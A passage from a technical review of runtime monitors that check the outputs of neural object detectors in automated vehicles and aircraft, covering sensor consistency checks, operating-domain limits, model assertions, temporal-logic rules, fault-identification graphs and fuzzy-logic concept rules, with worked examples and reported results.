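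The researchers tested the monitor with fault injection. They altered positions or speeds in a driving simulator's true list of objects, then compared the monitor's alarms with the errors they had introduced. One scene had pedestrians crossing a residential street, and the other was a busy crossroads.

The sensor check caught over 90% of constant position errors once they exceeded 0.7 metres, or 0.4 metres with cells 0.2 metres wide. On real lidar recordings from the nuScenes dataset, its recall levelled off at about 90% because some objects were partly or fully hidden. The motion check cannot catch a constant position error, since an object displaced by the same amount in every image still appears to move normally. It reliably caught sudden speed errors above 2 metres per second, but constant ones only above 6, twice the researchers' target of 3. A constant speed error of 3 metres per second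 shifts the predicted position by only 0.3 metres in a tenth of a second, which measurement error can hide.

With up to 0.3 metres of random noise in the positions, the sensor check raised no false alarms, and the motion check's false alarm rate stayed below 0.5%. On a low-power Intel Atom processor, the sensor check took 17 to 18 milliseconds and the motion check took 12 to 13, well within the 50 to 100 milliseconds between sensor updates.

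These detection rates may not hold for a real detector. Buerkle and colleagues injected errors at random, whereas real detectors tend to fail on distant or partly hidden objects, where the lidar also returns few points. They still expect better results in practice, because a real detector would not report fully hidden objects. They tested constant position errors only in the direction away from the car. An error that makes an object appear closer is harder to catch, but they argue that it only makes the car more cautious.

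### Fitting a model car to the sensor data

*Plausibility Verification For 3D Object Detectors Using Energy-Based Optimization* (Vivekanandan, Maier and Zöllner, 2022) treats excess caution as a safety risk, because a car that brakes for nothing can cause a rear-end collision. The paper's monitor tries to remove false cars from the output of MonoRUn, a network that estimates three-dimensional boxes from a single camera image. It scores each box with four "energies", which are unrelated to the energy score computed from logits. Each energy is zero when the box perfectly matches prior knowledge and grows with the mismatch.

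The height energy is the squared distance between the bottom of the box and the ground, so a car floating 1 metre up scores 1. The tilt energy is (1 − cos θ)², where θ is the angle between the box's vertical axis and a line perpendicular to the ground. Boxes that score above 0.5 fail immediately. This first screen is lenient enough to pass a car floating 0.6 metres up, which scores 0.36, or one tilted by 60 degrees, which scores 0.25.

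The other two energies need a three-dimensional model of an average car, which the researchers derived from computer-aided design files. One measures how far the lidar points inside the box lie from the model's surface. The other compares the model's outline in the camera image with the outline that a separate network, Mask R-CNN, draws around the car.

Since few cars match the average exactly, the program first moves, turns and reshapes the model to reduce a weighted sum of the energies, with most weight on the lidar points. It adjusts three numbers for position, four for rotation and five for shape. With this much freedom, the model can also fit a truck that the detector has labelled as a car. A further round of optimisation therefore puts more weight on contact with the ground. A model fitted to a real car already stands on the road, so its fit to the lidar points barely changes, but a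 model distorted to fit a truck has to move away from the points, which raises its lidar energy. The monitor rejects boxes whose final energy exceeds 0.5.

On the KITTI driving benchmark, the filter reduced false car detections and clearly improved on MonoRUn's average precision, a score that combines precision and recall. The researchers show these results in charts and give no figure for the reduction. The filter receives lidar data while MonoRUn uses only the camera image, so some of the gain may come from the extra sensor rather than from knowledge about cars.

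The filter can also delete real cars, creating missed detections. Lidar noise and motion blur caused such errors, and the program discards any box that contains too few lidar points or has no matching outline from Mask R-CNN. The filter is also slow. Each box took 680 milliseconds on average on an ordinary processor, so checking ten cars one after another would take nearly seven seconds. Vivekanandan and colleagues suggest moving the slowest step to a graphics processor.

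### Simulating the radar echo

A detector can get a vehicle's class, size and position right but its heading wrong. Over 20 metres, a heading error of 5 degrees shifts the vehicle's predicted path sideways by about 1.7 metres, which could turn a predicted near miss into a predicted collision. *Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar* (Engert, Zaumseil and Brandmeier, 2026) checks the heading by calculating what the radar should have received if the detector's bounding box were correct.

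The detector estimates a vehicle's position, size and heading from a single radar measurement. A physical model then calculates which sides of the vehicle face the radar and divides the edges into cells of 10 by 10 centimetres. For each cell, it calculates the strength of the echo, which falls with the fourth power of distance and depends on the angle at which the radar wave strikes the surface. It also predicts extra detections at the wheels, because parts of a rolling tyre move at anything from zero to twice the car's speed and the radar registers these speeds separately. The resulting radar signature gives the expected number and strength of detections in each cell.

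The program compares the expected signature with the observed points by the Wasserstein distance, the least effort that turns one distribution into the other. Effort means the share moved multiplied by the distance it moves. Suppose the model expects 60% of the detections in the first of three neighbouring cells, 30% in the second and 10% in the third, but the radar finds 20%, 30% and 50%. Moving 40% of the detections from the first cell to the third makes the two match, so the distance is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 cells, or 8 centimetres. Running totals P and Q of the two distributions give the same answer:

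W = Σₖ |Pₖ − Qₖ| = |0.6 − 0.2| + |0.9 − 0.5| + |1 − 1| = 0.8

The Wasserstein distance grows with how far the detections have moved, so a slightly rotated box produces only a small distance. A cell-by-cell comparison would give the same result whether the detections had moved by one cell or by ten.

The program rotates the box up to 10 degrees either way in 1-degree steps and calculates a new signature at each angle. For each of the 21 angles, it measures the distance for three features: where the detections lie, how many fall in each cell and how strong they are. It rescales each feature's distances so that the best angle gets 0 and the worst gets 1, adds the three numbers and adopts the angle with the lowest total. In one example, the detector's heading scored about 1.7 out of 3, and the best fit was 6 degrees away.

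Engert and colleagues recorded one test car in an indoor hall using a stationary radar with a range of 25 metres. They used 7,324 frames (single radar measurements) to train the detector and tune the physical model, and kept 1,192 for testing.

| Heading error | Detector alone | With physical model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.50° | 2.84° |
| Median | 2.24° | 1.84° |
| 95th percentile | 11.16° | 9.37° |
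| Frames with error under 2° | 34.5% | 41.8% |
| Frames with error of 5° or more | 23.7% | 15.9% |

The physical model cut the mean error by about a fifth and the number of large errors by about a third. The researchers report a very small probability that this happened by chance, but their test treats every frame as independent. Successive frames of one drive are very similar, and at the typical 120 frames per run, the test data amount to about ten drives by the same car.

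The model is also imprecise. When given the true box, which needed no correction, it still turned the heading by 3.35 degrees on average, so it cannot reliably distinguish a correct heading from one that is 3 degrees off. It also cannot fully correct errors of more than 10 degrees, which made up over 5% of the detector's errors. Engert and colleagues expect less benefit when only one side of the vehicle faces the radar, as in a head-on approach, which is an important case for a system meant to act just before a crash.

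So far, the method only corrects headings and raises no alarms. Because it rescales the scores in every frame, one angle always ranks best, even if all 21 fit badly. It would therefore give a ghost vehicle a new heading instead of rejecting it. Engineers could set a threshold on the distances before rescaling, or treat a large correction as a warning, but the study tests neither option. It also reports no run time.

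### Written operating limits

Measurements of the vehicle can also show that a detection is unreliable. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) studies an air taxi that must not land while people are on the landing pad. A network searches images from a downward-facing camera for people. The researchers used the training data and engineering judgement to set the network's operational design domain (ODD) at a height of 20 to 50 metres, a speed of up to 10 metres per second and a camera tilt of up to 10 degrees, within fixed boundaries on an airfield. The aircraft was allowed to fly higher and faster, up to 100 metres and 15 metres per second.

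An engineer can inspect the reason for each limit. People fill fewer pixels when seen from higher up, speed blurs the image, and tilt changes a person's apparent shape. The monitor reads position, speed and tilt from the flight sensors and compares them with the limits. It calculates height above ground by subtracting the terrain height on a stored map from the altitude given by satellite positioning.

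The team flew a six-rotor drone twelve times, with mannequins on the ground standing in for people on all but the first flight. They planned six of the flights to break the limits on height, speed or tilt, and labelled 587 of the 6,993 images by hand. The network's precision was 0.74 and its recall 0.51 across all the labelled images, compared with 0.96 and 0.87 for those taken within the limits.

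The limits thus separate conditions where the network works fairly well from those where it works badly. How much that helps in service depends on how often an aircraft leaves its limits, which these flights did on purpose. Torens and colleagues do not give the share of images that the monitor rejected, so readers cannot calculate from their results how much availability was lost. Dario and colleagues have since measured the value of an ODD monitor for runway detection.

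The network still missed 13% of the mannequins within the limits, and the ODD monitor would not raise an alarm on those images. The network's output also no longer counts as trustworthy below the lower height limit of 20 metres, so the system cannot rely on it during the final descent, when someone could still walk onto the pad. The monitor was not yet connected to the autopilot. It warned a pilot, who could look at the image and decide.

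For the last flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate blur. They compared four image properties: brightness, saturation, entropy (a measure of how varied the pixel values are) and the share of pixels that lie on edges. Only the share of edge pixels distinguished the blurred images, staying at or below 0.01 in those images and at or above 0.1 in the others.

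Operating limits protect only against conditions that someone thought to include. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) points out that an ODD monitor assumes a complete definition of the operating domain, which is hard to write for perception. The air taxi's limits, for instance, cover height and speed but not a person lying down or wearing grey on grey concrete. Torens and Gupta (2025), in *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation*, propose a model-based framework for developing, simulating and monitoring the ODD. Simulation could expose some of these omissions before flight.

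### Objects that have no box

Checks on a box's height, shape or radar echo cannot catch a pedestrian the detector misses, and an empty output is weak evidence that the road is clear. *SAFARI* (2026), a system for autonomously inspecting sites for hazards, lowers its estimate that an object is present when the detector finds nothing. Its detector gives a confidence score for each object it reports but does not estimate how often it misses objects. The system therefore relies on an assumed object size and distance, although lighting, background and lens flare also affect detection. In tests, it counted empty images as partial evidence of absence even at distances where the detector rarely found small objects.

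Another sensor can reveal a missed object. In the method of Geissler and colleagues, when a roadside sensor reports a pedestrian, any other sensor that has a clear view but reports nothing is counted as having missed them. The lidar grid of Buerkle and colleagues needs no second detector. If a cell is 90% likely to contain an obstacle and no reported object covers it, the conflict score is 0.9, which exceeds their threshold of 0.8 and indicates a missed object. However, their 2021 experiments measured displaced objects, not missing ones. Lidar also registers walls, hedges and bins, so such a monitor needs a way to ignore obstacles that the detector isn't meant to report. Neither method can find a pedestrian who is hidden from every sensor, for example behind a parked van.

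A map could help a monitor notice when the detector misses a fixed object. If the map shows a traffic light at a junction and the detector reports none, the monitor could raise an alarm. Geissler and colleagues use their map only to flag detected objects as doubtful when they appear off the road. Maps cannot list pedestrians, so to notice a missed pedestrian, a monitor without a second sensor has to rely on earlier images in which the detector found that person.

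## How can a monitor check consistency over time and between modules?

If a detector draws a box around a pedestrian in one image, misses them in the next and detects them again in the third, the second output is almost certainly wrong. Modules, the separate parts of a perception system, can also contradict each other, for instance when a lidar detector reports a person where the camera detector reports an empty road.

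### Model assertions

Programmers have long put assertions into ordinary software. An assertion checks a condition that should always hold, such as "the balance is never negative", and reports any breach. Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020), in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, apply the idea to neural networks. A model assertion is a short function that takes a model's recent inputs and outputs and returns a severity score, where zero means no sign of an error. The researchers wrote assertions for street video, automated driving, television news and heart recordings, and none took more than 60 lines of code. Four of them check object detectors:

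| Assertion | Raises a flag when | Share of flags that were detector errors |
|---|---|---|
| Flicker | An object vanishes and soon returns | 96% |
| Appear | An object shows up only briefly | 88% |
| Multibox | Three vehicle boxes overlap heavily | 100% |
| Agree | Lidar and camera boxes do not match | 98% |

Kang and colleagues measured these precisions by manually inspecting 50 randomly drawn flagged cases for each assertion. With so few cases, an assertion could score 100% even if its true precision were about 94%.

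For the flicker and appear assertions, a developer supplies a time limit T and a function that gives each object an identity. The program then flags any object that switches between present and absent more than once within T seconds. Suppose T is one second and the camera takes ten images a second. An object that is present, absent for one image and present again has switched twice in 0.2 seconds, so the program flags it. The program does not flag an object that disappears for good, because that object has switched only once.

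The flicker assertion therefore raises a flag late, only when the object returns and the detector is right again. If the detector loses a pedestrian for the last two seconds before a collision, the assertion never fires. The delay matters little for searching recorded video, which is how Kang and colleagues used their assertions. They write that they have not thoroughly evaluated them in real-time systems.

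High precision also does not show how many errors the assertions miss. The study measures this only for human labels. The researchers bought labels for 1,000 video frames from Scale AI, a labelling company, and found 32 wrong classes among 469 boxes. An assertion that each object should keep its class over time caught four of them. The other 28 were presumably consistent mistakes, such as calling a van a car in every frame, which detectors can make too.

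The assertions found errors that a confidence threshold would miss. In the street video, Kang and colleagues found some errors where the detector's confidence was at the 94th percentile of all boxes. A missing box has no confidence score, so for flicker they averaged the confidence of the boxes before and after the gap.

### Retraining on flagged images

Flagged images are also useful as training data. Kang and colleagues first used the flags to choose images for people to label. In the first round, their program draws images evenly from all the assertions. After each retraining, it measures how much each assertion's number of flags has fallen and draws more images from the assertions with the largest drops. If flicker flags fell by 20% and multibox flags by 5%, it would draw from them at a ratio of four to one. It still draws a quarter of the images evenly, so that no assertion drops out.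 On the street video, this method reached a target accuracy with 40% fewer labels than selecting images at random or by low confidence.

The second use needs no new human labels. When a detected car disappears for one frame, which is called flicker, a program can fill in the missing box by averaging the car's positions in nearby frames. After Kang and colleagues retrained a detector on 750 frames with flicker and 250 random frames, its mean average precision on video from a different day rose from 34.4 to 49.9. For automated driving, they filled gaps in the camera's output with boxes from the lidar detector, and the score rose from 10.6 to 14.1.

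Some of the gain on street video probably came from adapting the detector to that street, because its original training set contained only still photographs from elsewhere. Retraining can also make the monitor a less reliable measure of quality. A detector trained to stop flickering will trigger fewer flags but may still miss the same pedestrian in every frame, in which case the drop in flags would overstate the improvement.

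### Rules in temporal logic

Kang and colleagues suggest that some assertions about time would be easier to write in a dedicated language. One such language is temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators for time, such as □ ("always from now on") and ○ ("in the next frame"). Engineers already use temporal logics to check signals such as speed or pressure, but those logics require a fixed number of signals, and the number of objects in a camera image changes from frame to frame.

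Timed Quality Temporal Logic, which Dokhanchi and others introduced in 2018, removes this limit with quantifiers. The expression ∀a means "for every object a in this frame", and ∃b means "there is an object b in this frame". C(a) stands for the object's class and P(a) for the detector's confidence in it. An engineer might want this rule: a confidently detected pedestrian away from the image edge persists in the next frame with the same class. In symbols:

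□ ∀a. [ C(a) = pedestrian ∧ P(a) > 0.8 ∧ inner(a) ⇒ ○ ∃b. ( b = a ∧ C(b) = pedestrian ) ]

Here ∧ means "and", ⇒ means "implies", and inner(a) is true if box a is far enough from the edge that the person cannot leave the picture within one frame. The expression b = a means a tracker has given both boxes the same identity number.

Suppose the tracker follows one person, number 7, who stays near the middle of the image for five frames:

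| Frame | Output for number 7 | Does the condition apply? | Next frame | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pedestrian, 0.91 | Yes | Pedestrian | Holds |
| 2 | Pedestrian, 0.88 | Yes | Cyclist | Broken |
| 3 | Cyclist, 0.85 | No | Not relevant | Holds |
| 4 | Pedestrian, 0.86 | Yes | No box | Broken |
| 5 | No box | No | Not relevant | Holds |

The monitor finds the first breach when frame 3 arrives and the second when frame 5 arrives. The rule holds in frame 3 only because it covers pedestrians and the detector has reported a cyclist. If the confidence in frame 4 had been 0.79, the rule would also have held there, and the monitor would have missed the disappearance. With a lower confidence limit, the monitor would catch more such cases, but it would also flag ghost pedestrians that rightly disappear.

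Some rules need to measure time. The freeze operator stores the moment at which the monitor selects an object, so that a later part of the formula can refer back to it. For example, "a cyclist does not become a pedestrian within one second" becomes:

□ ∀a@x. [ C(a) = cyclist ⇒ □ ( τ − x ≤ 1 ⇒ ¬ ( C(a) = pedestrian ) ) ]

The variable x holds the stored time, τ is the current time and ¬ means "not". Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, show this mistake in a recording from the KITTI driving dataset. A detector labelled a rider as a cyclist in two frames and as a pedestrian in the third, less than a tenth of a second after the first. If the strict rule is too hard for a detector to meet, they suggest allowing one second for a new object's class to settle, or requiring the right class in only four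 frames out of five.

### Comparing boxes across frames

Timed Quality Temporal Logic cannot compare regions of space, so it cannot express that two boxes overlap or that an object should not jump across the image. Hekmatnejad and colleagues therefore developed Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic, which adds intersections, unions and areas. An engineer can use it to require that every three-dimensional box contains at least one lidar point, or that a car's box overlaps its own earlier position by at least 10%.

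Overlap limits depend on the camera's frame rate. At ten frames a second, a pedestrian half a metre wide who walks at 1.5 metres per second across the view of a stationary camera moves 0.15 metres between frames, and the new box covers 70% of the old one. At two frames a second, the pedestrian moves 0.75 metres and the boxes do not overlap. Kang and colleagues had the same problem with the nuScenes driving dataset, which has only two labelled frames a second, so they did not use the flicker assertion on it.

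Hekmatnejad and colleagues also used the new logic to check the human labels in public driving datasets, which engineers treat as correct, and found inconsistencies. This check needs no second set of labels because the rules test the labels against one another.

Formulas have an exact meaning, which helps a carmaker and a supplier agree on what a detector must do. But Cheng and colleagues caution that formal specifications of perception usually cover only some of the important aspects of safety.

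### Checking rules while driving

Hekmatnejad and colleagues check recordings, where the whole sequence is available, but a car has to decide as images arrive. *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool for this. The tool reads rules in a close relative of Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic and keeps recent frames in a buffer. The buffer's size is the number of past frames the rule requires (the history) plus the number of later frames it requires (the horizon).

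PerceMon can decide any rule with a finite history and horizon. The persistence rule above has a horizon of one frame, so at ten frames a second the verdict on each frame comes 0.1 seconds later. A rule that looks one second ahead needs ten later frames. "The object keeps its class until it disappears" has no fixed horizon, so an engineer has to add a time limit before PerceMon can check it.

Balakrishnan and colleagues tested the tool in the CARLA driving simulator, using a YOLO detector to find objects and the DeepSORT tracker to give them identities. One scene had a cyclist crossing a poorly lit road after sunset, and the other had a partly hidden pedestrian who suddenly stepped out. The team checked two rules. The first required each object's bounding box to overlap its previous one by at least 30%. The second required any object detected away from the image edge with confidence above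 0.8 to have been present in the previous frame with confidence above 0.7.

That second rule checks backwards in time. On the five-frame trace above, it finds nothing wrong in frame 5, because there is no box to check, and it would fire only if the person returned in frame 6. It would also fire when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van and the detector recognises them at once, because that person was not in the previous frame. A forward rule catches a disappearance as it happens, but it can raise a false alarm when someone walks behind the van. To cover both cases, an engineer needs both rules and some way to recognise hidden areas.

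PerceMon checked either rule in about 7 microseconds a frame with an average of two objects in view. With five objects it took 14 to 23 microseconds, and with ten it took 540 to 630, still less than a millisecond. The time grows quickly because the program may have to try every combination of objects. A rule that quantifies over two objects has 100 combinations when ten are in view, and a rule over three has 1,000. A crowded crossing could contain fifty people, far more than in these tests. The study measured only computing time, not how many detector errors the rules caught or how often they raised false alarms.

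### When the tracker is wrong

All rules about object persistence depend on the tracker. If the tracker loses pedestrian 7 behind a lamp post and assigns her number 12 when she reappears, the monitor records one disappearance and one sudden arrival, although the detector may have made no mistake. If the tracker swaps the numbers of two pedestrians, a rule about class does not detect the swap, because both still have the right class.

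In Kang and colleagues' results, the appear assertion's precision was 88% when only detector errors counted, but 100% when errors in matching objects also counted. So in 6 of the 50 flagged cases, the fault was in the code that linked boxes between frames.

A tracker can also discard the evidence a monitor needs to detect a contradiction. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software discarded an object's history whenever its label changed. A monitor that relied on those histories to check that objects keep their class would have had little to compare. It would have needed its own way to link objects over time, for instance by position alone.

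Hekmatnejad and colleagues assume that the tracker gives every object a unique and lasting identity. They write that relaxing this assumption would require probabilistic reasoning, which their logic lacks, though rules about relative position can expose some wrong identities.

Rules about consistency over time cannot catch the error when a detector misses the same pedestrian in every frame. To catch it, a monitor needs information from another module.

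### Deciding which module is wrong

When a camera and a lidar disagree, the monitor can raise an alarm without identifying which of them failed. Engineers call this fault detection. Working out which part failed is called fault identification, and the best response may depend on it. If only the camera has failed, a car could continue slowly on its lidar and radar. A developer also needs to know which part to repair.

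*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) proposes a diagnostic graph for identifying faults. One set of nodes represents failure modes, the specific ways a module or its output can be wrong, such as "the camera output misses an object". Each consistency test links the failure modes that could make it fail. For example, a test that compares camera and lidar objects links a missed detection by the camera to one by the lidar. The graph can also contain prior knowledge, such as the fact that a module has failed if its output is wrong. The monitor looks for the failure modes that explain the results of all the tests.

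When a camera, a lidar and a radar all have a clear view of the same pedestrian, a monitor can test whether each pair of sensors agrees. A test fails if one sensor in the pair reports the pedestrian and the other does not.

| What is wrong | Camera–lidar | Camera–radar | Lidar–radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Camera misses her | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Lidar misses her | Fail | Pass | Fail |
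| Radar misses her | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Camera and lidar miss her | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| All three miss her | Pass | Pass | Pass |

If at most one sensor is wrong, each fault gives a different pattern of test results, so the monitor can identify the faulty sensor with certainty. This no longer holds if two can be wrong. When the camera and lidar both miss the pedestrian, the results are the same as when the radar alone fails, so the monitor would identify the radar as faulty even though it is the only sensor that is right. If all three miss her, every test passes.

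Antonante and colleagues adapt a theorem from the 1970s about faulty processors in a computer to state when identification is unique. It covers tests that link two failure modes each. Such a test must pass if neither failure mode is active and fail if exactly one is, but it may give either result if both are. Let N be the number of failure modes. The monitor can always identify up to κ simultaneous faults if three conditions hold:

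1. κ ≤ (N − 1) / 2.
2. Every failure mode takes part in at least κ tests.
3. For every whole number q from 0 to κ − 1, any group of N − 2κ + q failure modes shares tests with more than q failure modes outside the group.

With three sensors, the first condition gives κ ≤ 1. Each sensor takes part in two tests and shares a test with both of the others, so the remaining conditions also hold for κ = 1. With two sensors, κ is zero, so the monitor can detect a disagreement but cannot identify which sensor caused it. Identifying any two simultaneous faults requires at least five failure modes with enough tests between them.

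Real tests are less reliable than the theorem requires. A test may pass even though one sensor is wrong, for example because the pedestrian stands just outside the area both sensors cover. If a failed test always indicates a fault but a pass gives no information, κ drops to zero and the guarantee no longer holds.

### Three ways to find the fault

Antonante and colleagues compare three kinds of algorithm that work on the same graph.

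The deterministic algorithm looks for the smallest set of faults that explains the failed tests. Write fᵢ = 1 if failure mode i is active and fᵢ = 0 if it is not. The program minimises

Σᵢ fᵢ

on the condition that every failed test involves at least one active failure mode. If both tests on the camera fail, blaming the camera needs one fault, while blaming the other two sensors needs two, so the program blames the camera. But if only the camera–lidar test fails, either sensor alone explains the result, and the program has no basis for choosing between them. In the experiments, this version treated passed tests as no evidence at all.

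The probabilistic algorithm, called a factor graph, uses how often each part fails and how reliable each test is. Suppose dᵢ is the probability that fault i makes a test fail, and aᵢ is the probability that the test fails because of part i although that part is healthy. The probability that the test passes is then a product over the parts it compares:

Pr(pass) = Π (1 − dᵢ) over faulty parts × Π (1 − aᵢ) over healthy parts

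Suppose the camera is wrong in 10% of frames and the lidar in 2%, with d = 0.9 and a = 0.02 for both. If their test fails, there is about a 62% chance that only the camera is wrong, an 11% chance that only the lidar is wrong, and a 25% chance that neither is wrong and the test has given a false alarm. If the camera were also wrong in only 2% of frames, a false alarm would be the most likely explanation, with a probability just over 50%. The program learns these numbers from labelled examples.

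The third kind of algorithm is a graph neural network, of which Antonante and colleagues tried four designs. The network gives each failure mode and each test result a list of numbers, updates each list several times using its neighbours' lists, and then predicts which failure modes are active. It learns the whole calculation from labelled examples rather than using a hand-written formula.

### The simulation and its results

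The researchers applied the algorithms to Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, in the LGSVL driving simulator. Apollo detects obstacles separately with a camera, a lidar and a radar, then merges the three lists into a fourth. Each list could miss objects or contain ghosts, misplace an object by more than 2.5 metres, or misclassify it. These three types of error across four lists, plus one further failure mode for each module, make 16 failure modes. Each pair of lists had a test for each type of error, 18 tests in all.

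The test for missed objects and ghosts only compares how many objects each sensor reports in the area both cover. If a camera misses a pedestrian and reports a ghost elsewhere in that area, the counts match and the test passes. The position test would probably catch the error, because the program pairs the objects and finds a large distance between them, but the monitor could then record a wrong position instead of a missed pedestrian.

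The team built ten difficult scenarios and ran them at different times of day and in rain and fog. The scenarios included a pedestrian hidden by a parked truck, an overturned truck across the lane and two turkeys walking into the road. The monitor ran its tests every 0.3 seconds, which produced 1,650 samples. The team used 1,320 for training, 165 for validation and 165 for testing.

Two simple rules served as baselines. One marks every part involved in a failed test as faulty. The other marks the less reliable part, according to a fixed ranking that the researchers wrote: radar, then merged list, then lidar, then camera.

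| Method | All 16 failure modes labelled correctly | The 12 output failure modes only | Correct on whether any output is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame every part | 84.9% | 89.1% | 89.1% |
| Blame the less reliable part | 92.4% | 94.7% | 89.1% |
| Deterministic | 91.1% | 93.7% | 89.1% |
| Factor graph | 93.3% | 96.7% | 88.5% |
| Best graph neural network | 92.8% | 96.5% | 89.1% |

The percentages in the first two columns are averages over the individual failure modes. The factor graph was the most accurate at finding the fault, but it beat the fixed ranking by only 0.9 percentage points, or 24 of 2,640 decisions (165 test samples with 16 failure modes each). The ranking, which is one line of written knowledge about which sensors to trust, therefore came close to methods that learned from 1,320 labelled samples. It suits this car and these scenarios, and another vehicle might need a different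 one.

The sophisticated methods were no better at deciding whether any output was wrong than the simplest rule, which treats every failed test as a fault. The difference between 88.5% and 89.1% is a single test sample. A car that brakes after any alarm could therefore use the simplest rule. Antonante and colleagues reach the same conclusion and recommend the factor graph for identifying the fault.

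High accuracy can also hide missed faults, because most failure modes are inactive most of the time. The factor graph had 85% precision and 67% recall, so it missed about a third of the active failure modes. The best graph neural network had slightly higher precision (87%) but lower recall (61%).

The researchers then joined the graphs from two successive moments and added tests between them, such as whether an object had moved too far. The highest precision for output faults rose from about 90% to 97%. The factor graph's overall accuracy barely changed, from 93.3% to 93.6%, while the deterministic algorithm's fell from 91.1% to 89.3%. The factor graph was fast enough in both cases, taking 0.8 milliseconds for a single moment and 2.5 milliseconds for two.

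### How far the guarantees reach

If the tests are well-behaved, the theorem guarantees that the monitor can identify up to three simultaneous faults in the Apollo graph. The deterministic algorithm in the experiment did not assume well-behaved tests and disregarded passing results, so the theorem does not guarantee that it can identify even one fault.

Antonante and colleagues also derive a statistical guarantee that applies to all the algorithms. With probability 1 − δ, the expected number of wrong labels per sample is at most

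ĥ + N √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

where ĥ is the average number of mistakes on n labelled samples. For 16 failure modes, 1,650 samples and 95% confidence, the second term is about 0.5 mistakes. Four times as much data would halve it. The bound requires independent samples from the conditions that the car will meet in service. Samples taken 0.3 seconds apart in ten scripted scenes are far from independent, and a simulator may not reproduce the errors of real sensors. The researchers left tests on real data to future work.

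### A deer that two sensors missed

Another scenario tested the factor graph on something outside its training data, a deer crossing a straight road. The radar detected the deer, but the camera did not. The test between them failed, and the monitor correctly identified the camera as faulty 7.2 seconds before the collision. The car was travelling at 8.4 metres per second and could have stopped in 1.4 seconds. In ten runs with different light and weather, the alarm came 7.5 seconds before the collision on average, and there were no false alarms. The monitor was not connected to the brakes, so the experiment did not test whether the car would have avoided the deer.

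The alarm stopped as the car approached, when the deer left the radar's field of view and entered the lidar's. The lidar also missed it. For a few metres, both sensors that should have detected the deer showed an empty road, so every test passed and the monitor reported no fault. The alarm returned only when the deer came back into the radar's view.

Antonante and colleagues suggest that a better test would predict where the deer should be after it leaves the radar's view, since it is unlikely to have disappeared. The monitor could then keep the alarm on until a sensor provided good evidence that the road was clear. Remembering objects would also prolong false alarms, because a radar ghost that leaves the field of view would stay in memory until another sensor could rule it out.

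## How can rules be tied to what a network has learned?

If the camera and the lidar both miss a pedestrian, comparing their outputs will not reveal the error. The camera's network may still have responded to part of her, such as the legs visible below an open van door. A rule that legs belong to people could then expose the missed detection. But a typical pedestrian detector outputs only boxes, a few class labels and confidence scores. It has no output for "leg", and everything else it has extracted from the image exists only as lists of numbers inside the network.

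In *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022) looked for a way to apply such rules without rebuilding the detector. Most detectors never learn to report parts of objects, because labelling is expensive and developers therefore keep the set of output labels small. The researchers trained small extra models to find named concepts in the detector's internal activations.

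### Finding a leg in a list of numbers

Many detectors are convolutional networks. Each layer of such a network divides the image into a grid and stores a list of numbers for every cell. A concept model converts the list h(p) for cell p into a score between 0 and 1:

c(p) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h(p) + b)))

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number, and b is a constant. Developers fit both to images in which people have marked the concept, without changing the detector. The weights w form the concept embedding, the direction in the network's internal space that corresponds to "leg".

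Suppose each cell has three numbers, and that the weights for "leg" are (2, −1, 1) and b is −2. A cell with the values (2, 0.5, 1) gives a sum of 4 − 0.5 + 1 − 2 = 2.5 and a score of 0.92. A cell with the values (0.5, 1, 0) gives a sum of −2 and a score of 0.12. Repeating this for every cell produces a map of where the network's features suggest a leg.

Schwalbe and colleagues made such maps for five body parts in two detectors, Mask R-CNN and the smaller EfficientDet D1. They used MS COCO, a large public collection of everyday photographs in which annotators had marked points such as eyes and ankles. Across the test images, the intersection over union (IoU) between the maps and the true regions was as follows:

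| Concept | Mask R-CNN | EfficientDet D1 |
|---|---|---|
| Eye | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Arm | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Leg | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Ankle | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Wrist | 0.18 | 0.15 |

These maps are rough. Some of the mismatch probably comes from the labels, because a marked point gives an ankle's position but not its outline, and the researchers had to derive regions from the points. A monitor can tolerate some imprecision, since it only has to detect a leg at roughly this spot.

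### A rule with degrees of truth

Schwalbe and colleagues tested the rule "heads and limbs belong to a person". In ordinary logic, a statement is either true or false, so each concept score would first have to be converted to one or the other. Fuzzy logic allows any truth value between 0 and 1, which preserves the difference between a score of 0.51 and one of 0.99.

There are several versions of fuzzy logic. In product logic, "x or y" has the truth value x + y − xy. Let a be the truth value of "this pixel shows a body part" and b that of "this pixel belongs to a detected person". The rule that a implies b then has the truth value

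F = 1 − a + ab

and the strength of the alarm is

M = 1 − F = a(1 − b)

If a pixel scores 0.8 for leg and 0.5 for ankle, the truth value of "body part" is 0.8 + 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.9. If the only person box covering the pixel has a confidence of 0.2, the rule's truth value is 1 − 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28 and the alarm is 0.72. With a confidence of 0.95, the alarm would be less than 0.05.

Graded values help most near the threshold. If a is 0.55 and b is 0.45, the rule counts as fully broken under yes-or-no logic with a threshold of 0.5, whereas the graded alarm is only 0.30. But product logic can also combine several weak signals into a much stronger one. Five body parts that each score 0.1 have a combined score of 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41, although none of them is likely to be present.

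To decide whether a whole image is suspicious, the monitor averages the alarm over every window of 33 by 33 pixels, each about as tall as a head in the test images, and takes the highest average. A single noisy pixel therefore has almost no effect. The calculation needs no second run of the detector and adds little computing time.

### What the fuzzy rule caught

Schwalbe and colleagues counted an image as faulty if missed people filled at least half of any such window. For individual pixels, the alarm separated missed people from everything else fairly well, with an area under the ROC curve (AUROC) of 0.83 for Mask R-CNN and 0.85 for EfficientDet. It was much less reliable at identifying faulty images, with best AUROCs of 0.63 and 0.70.

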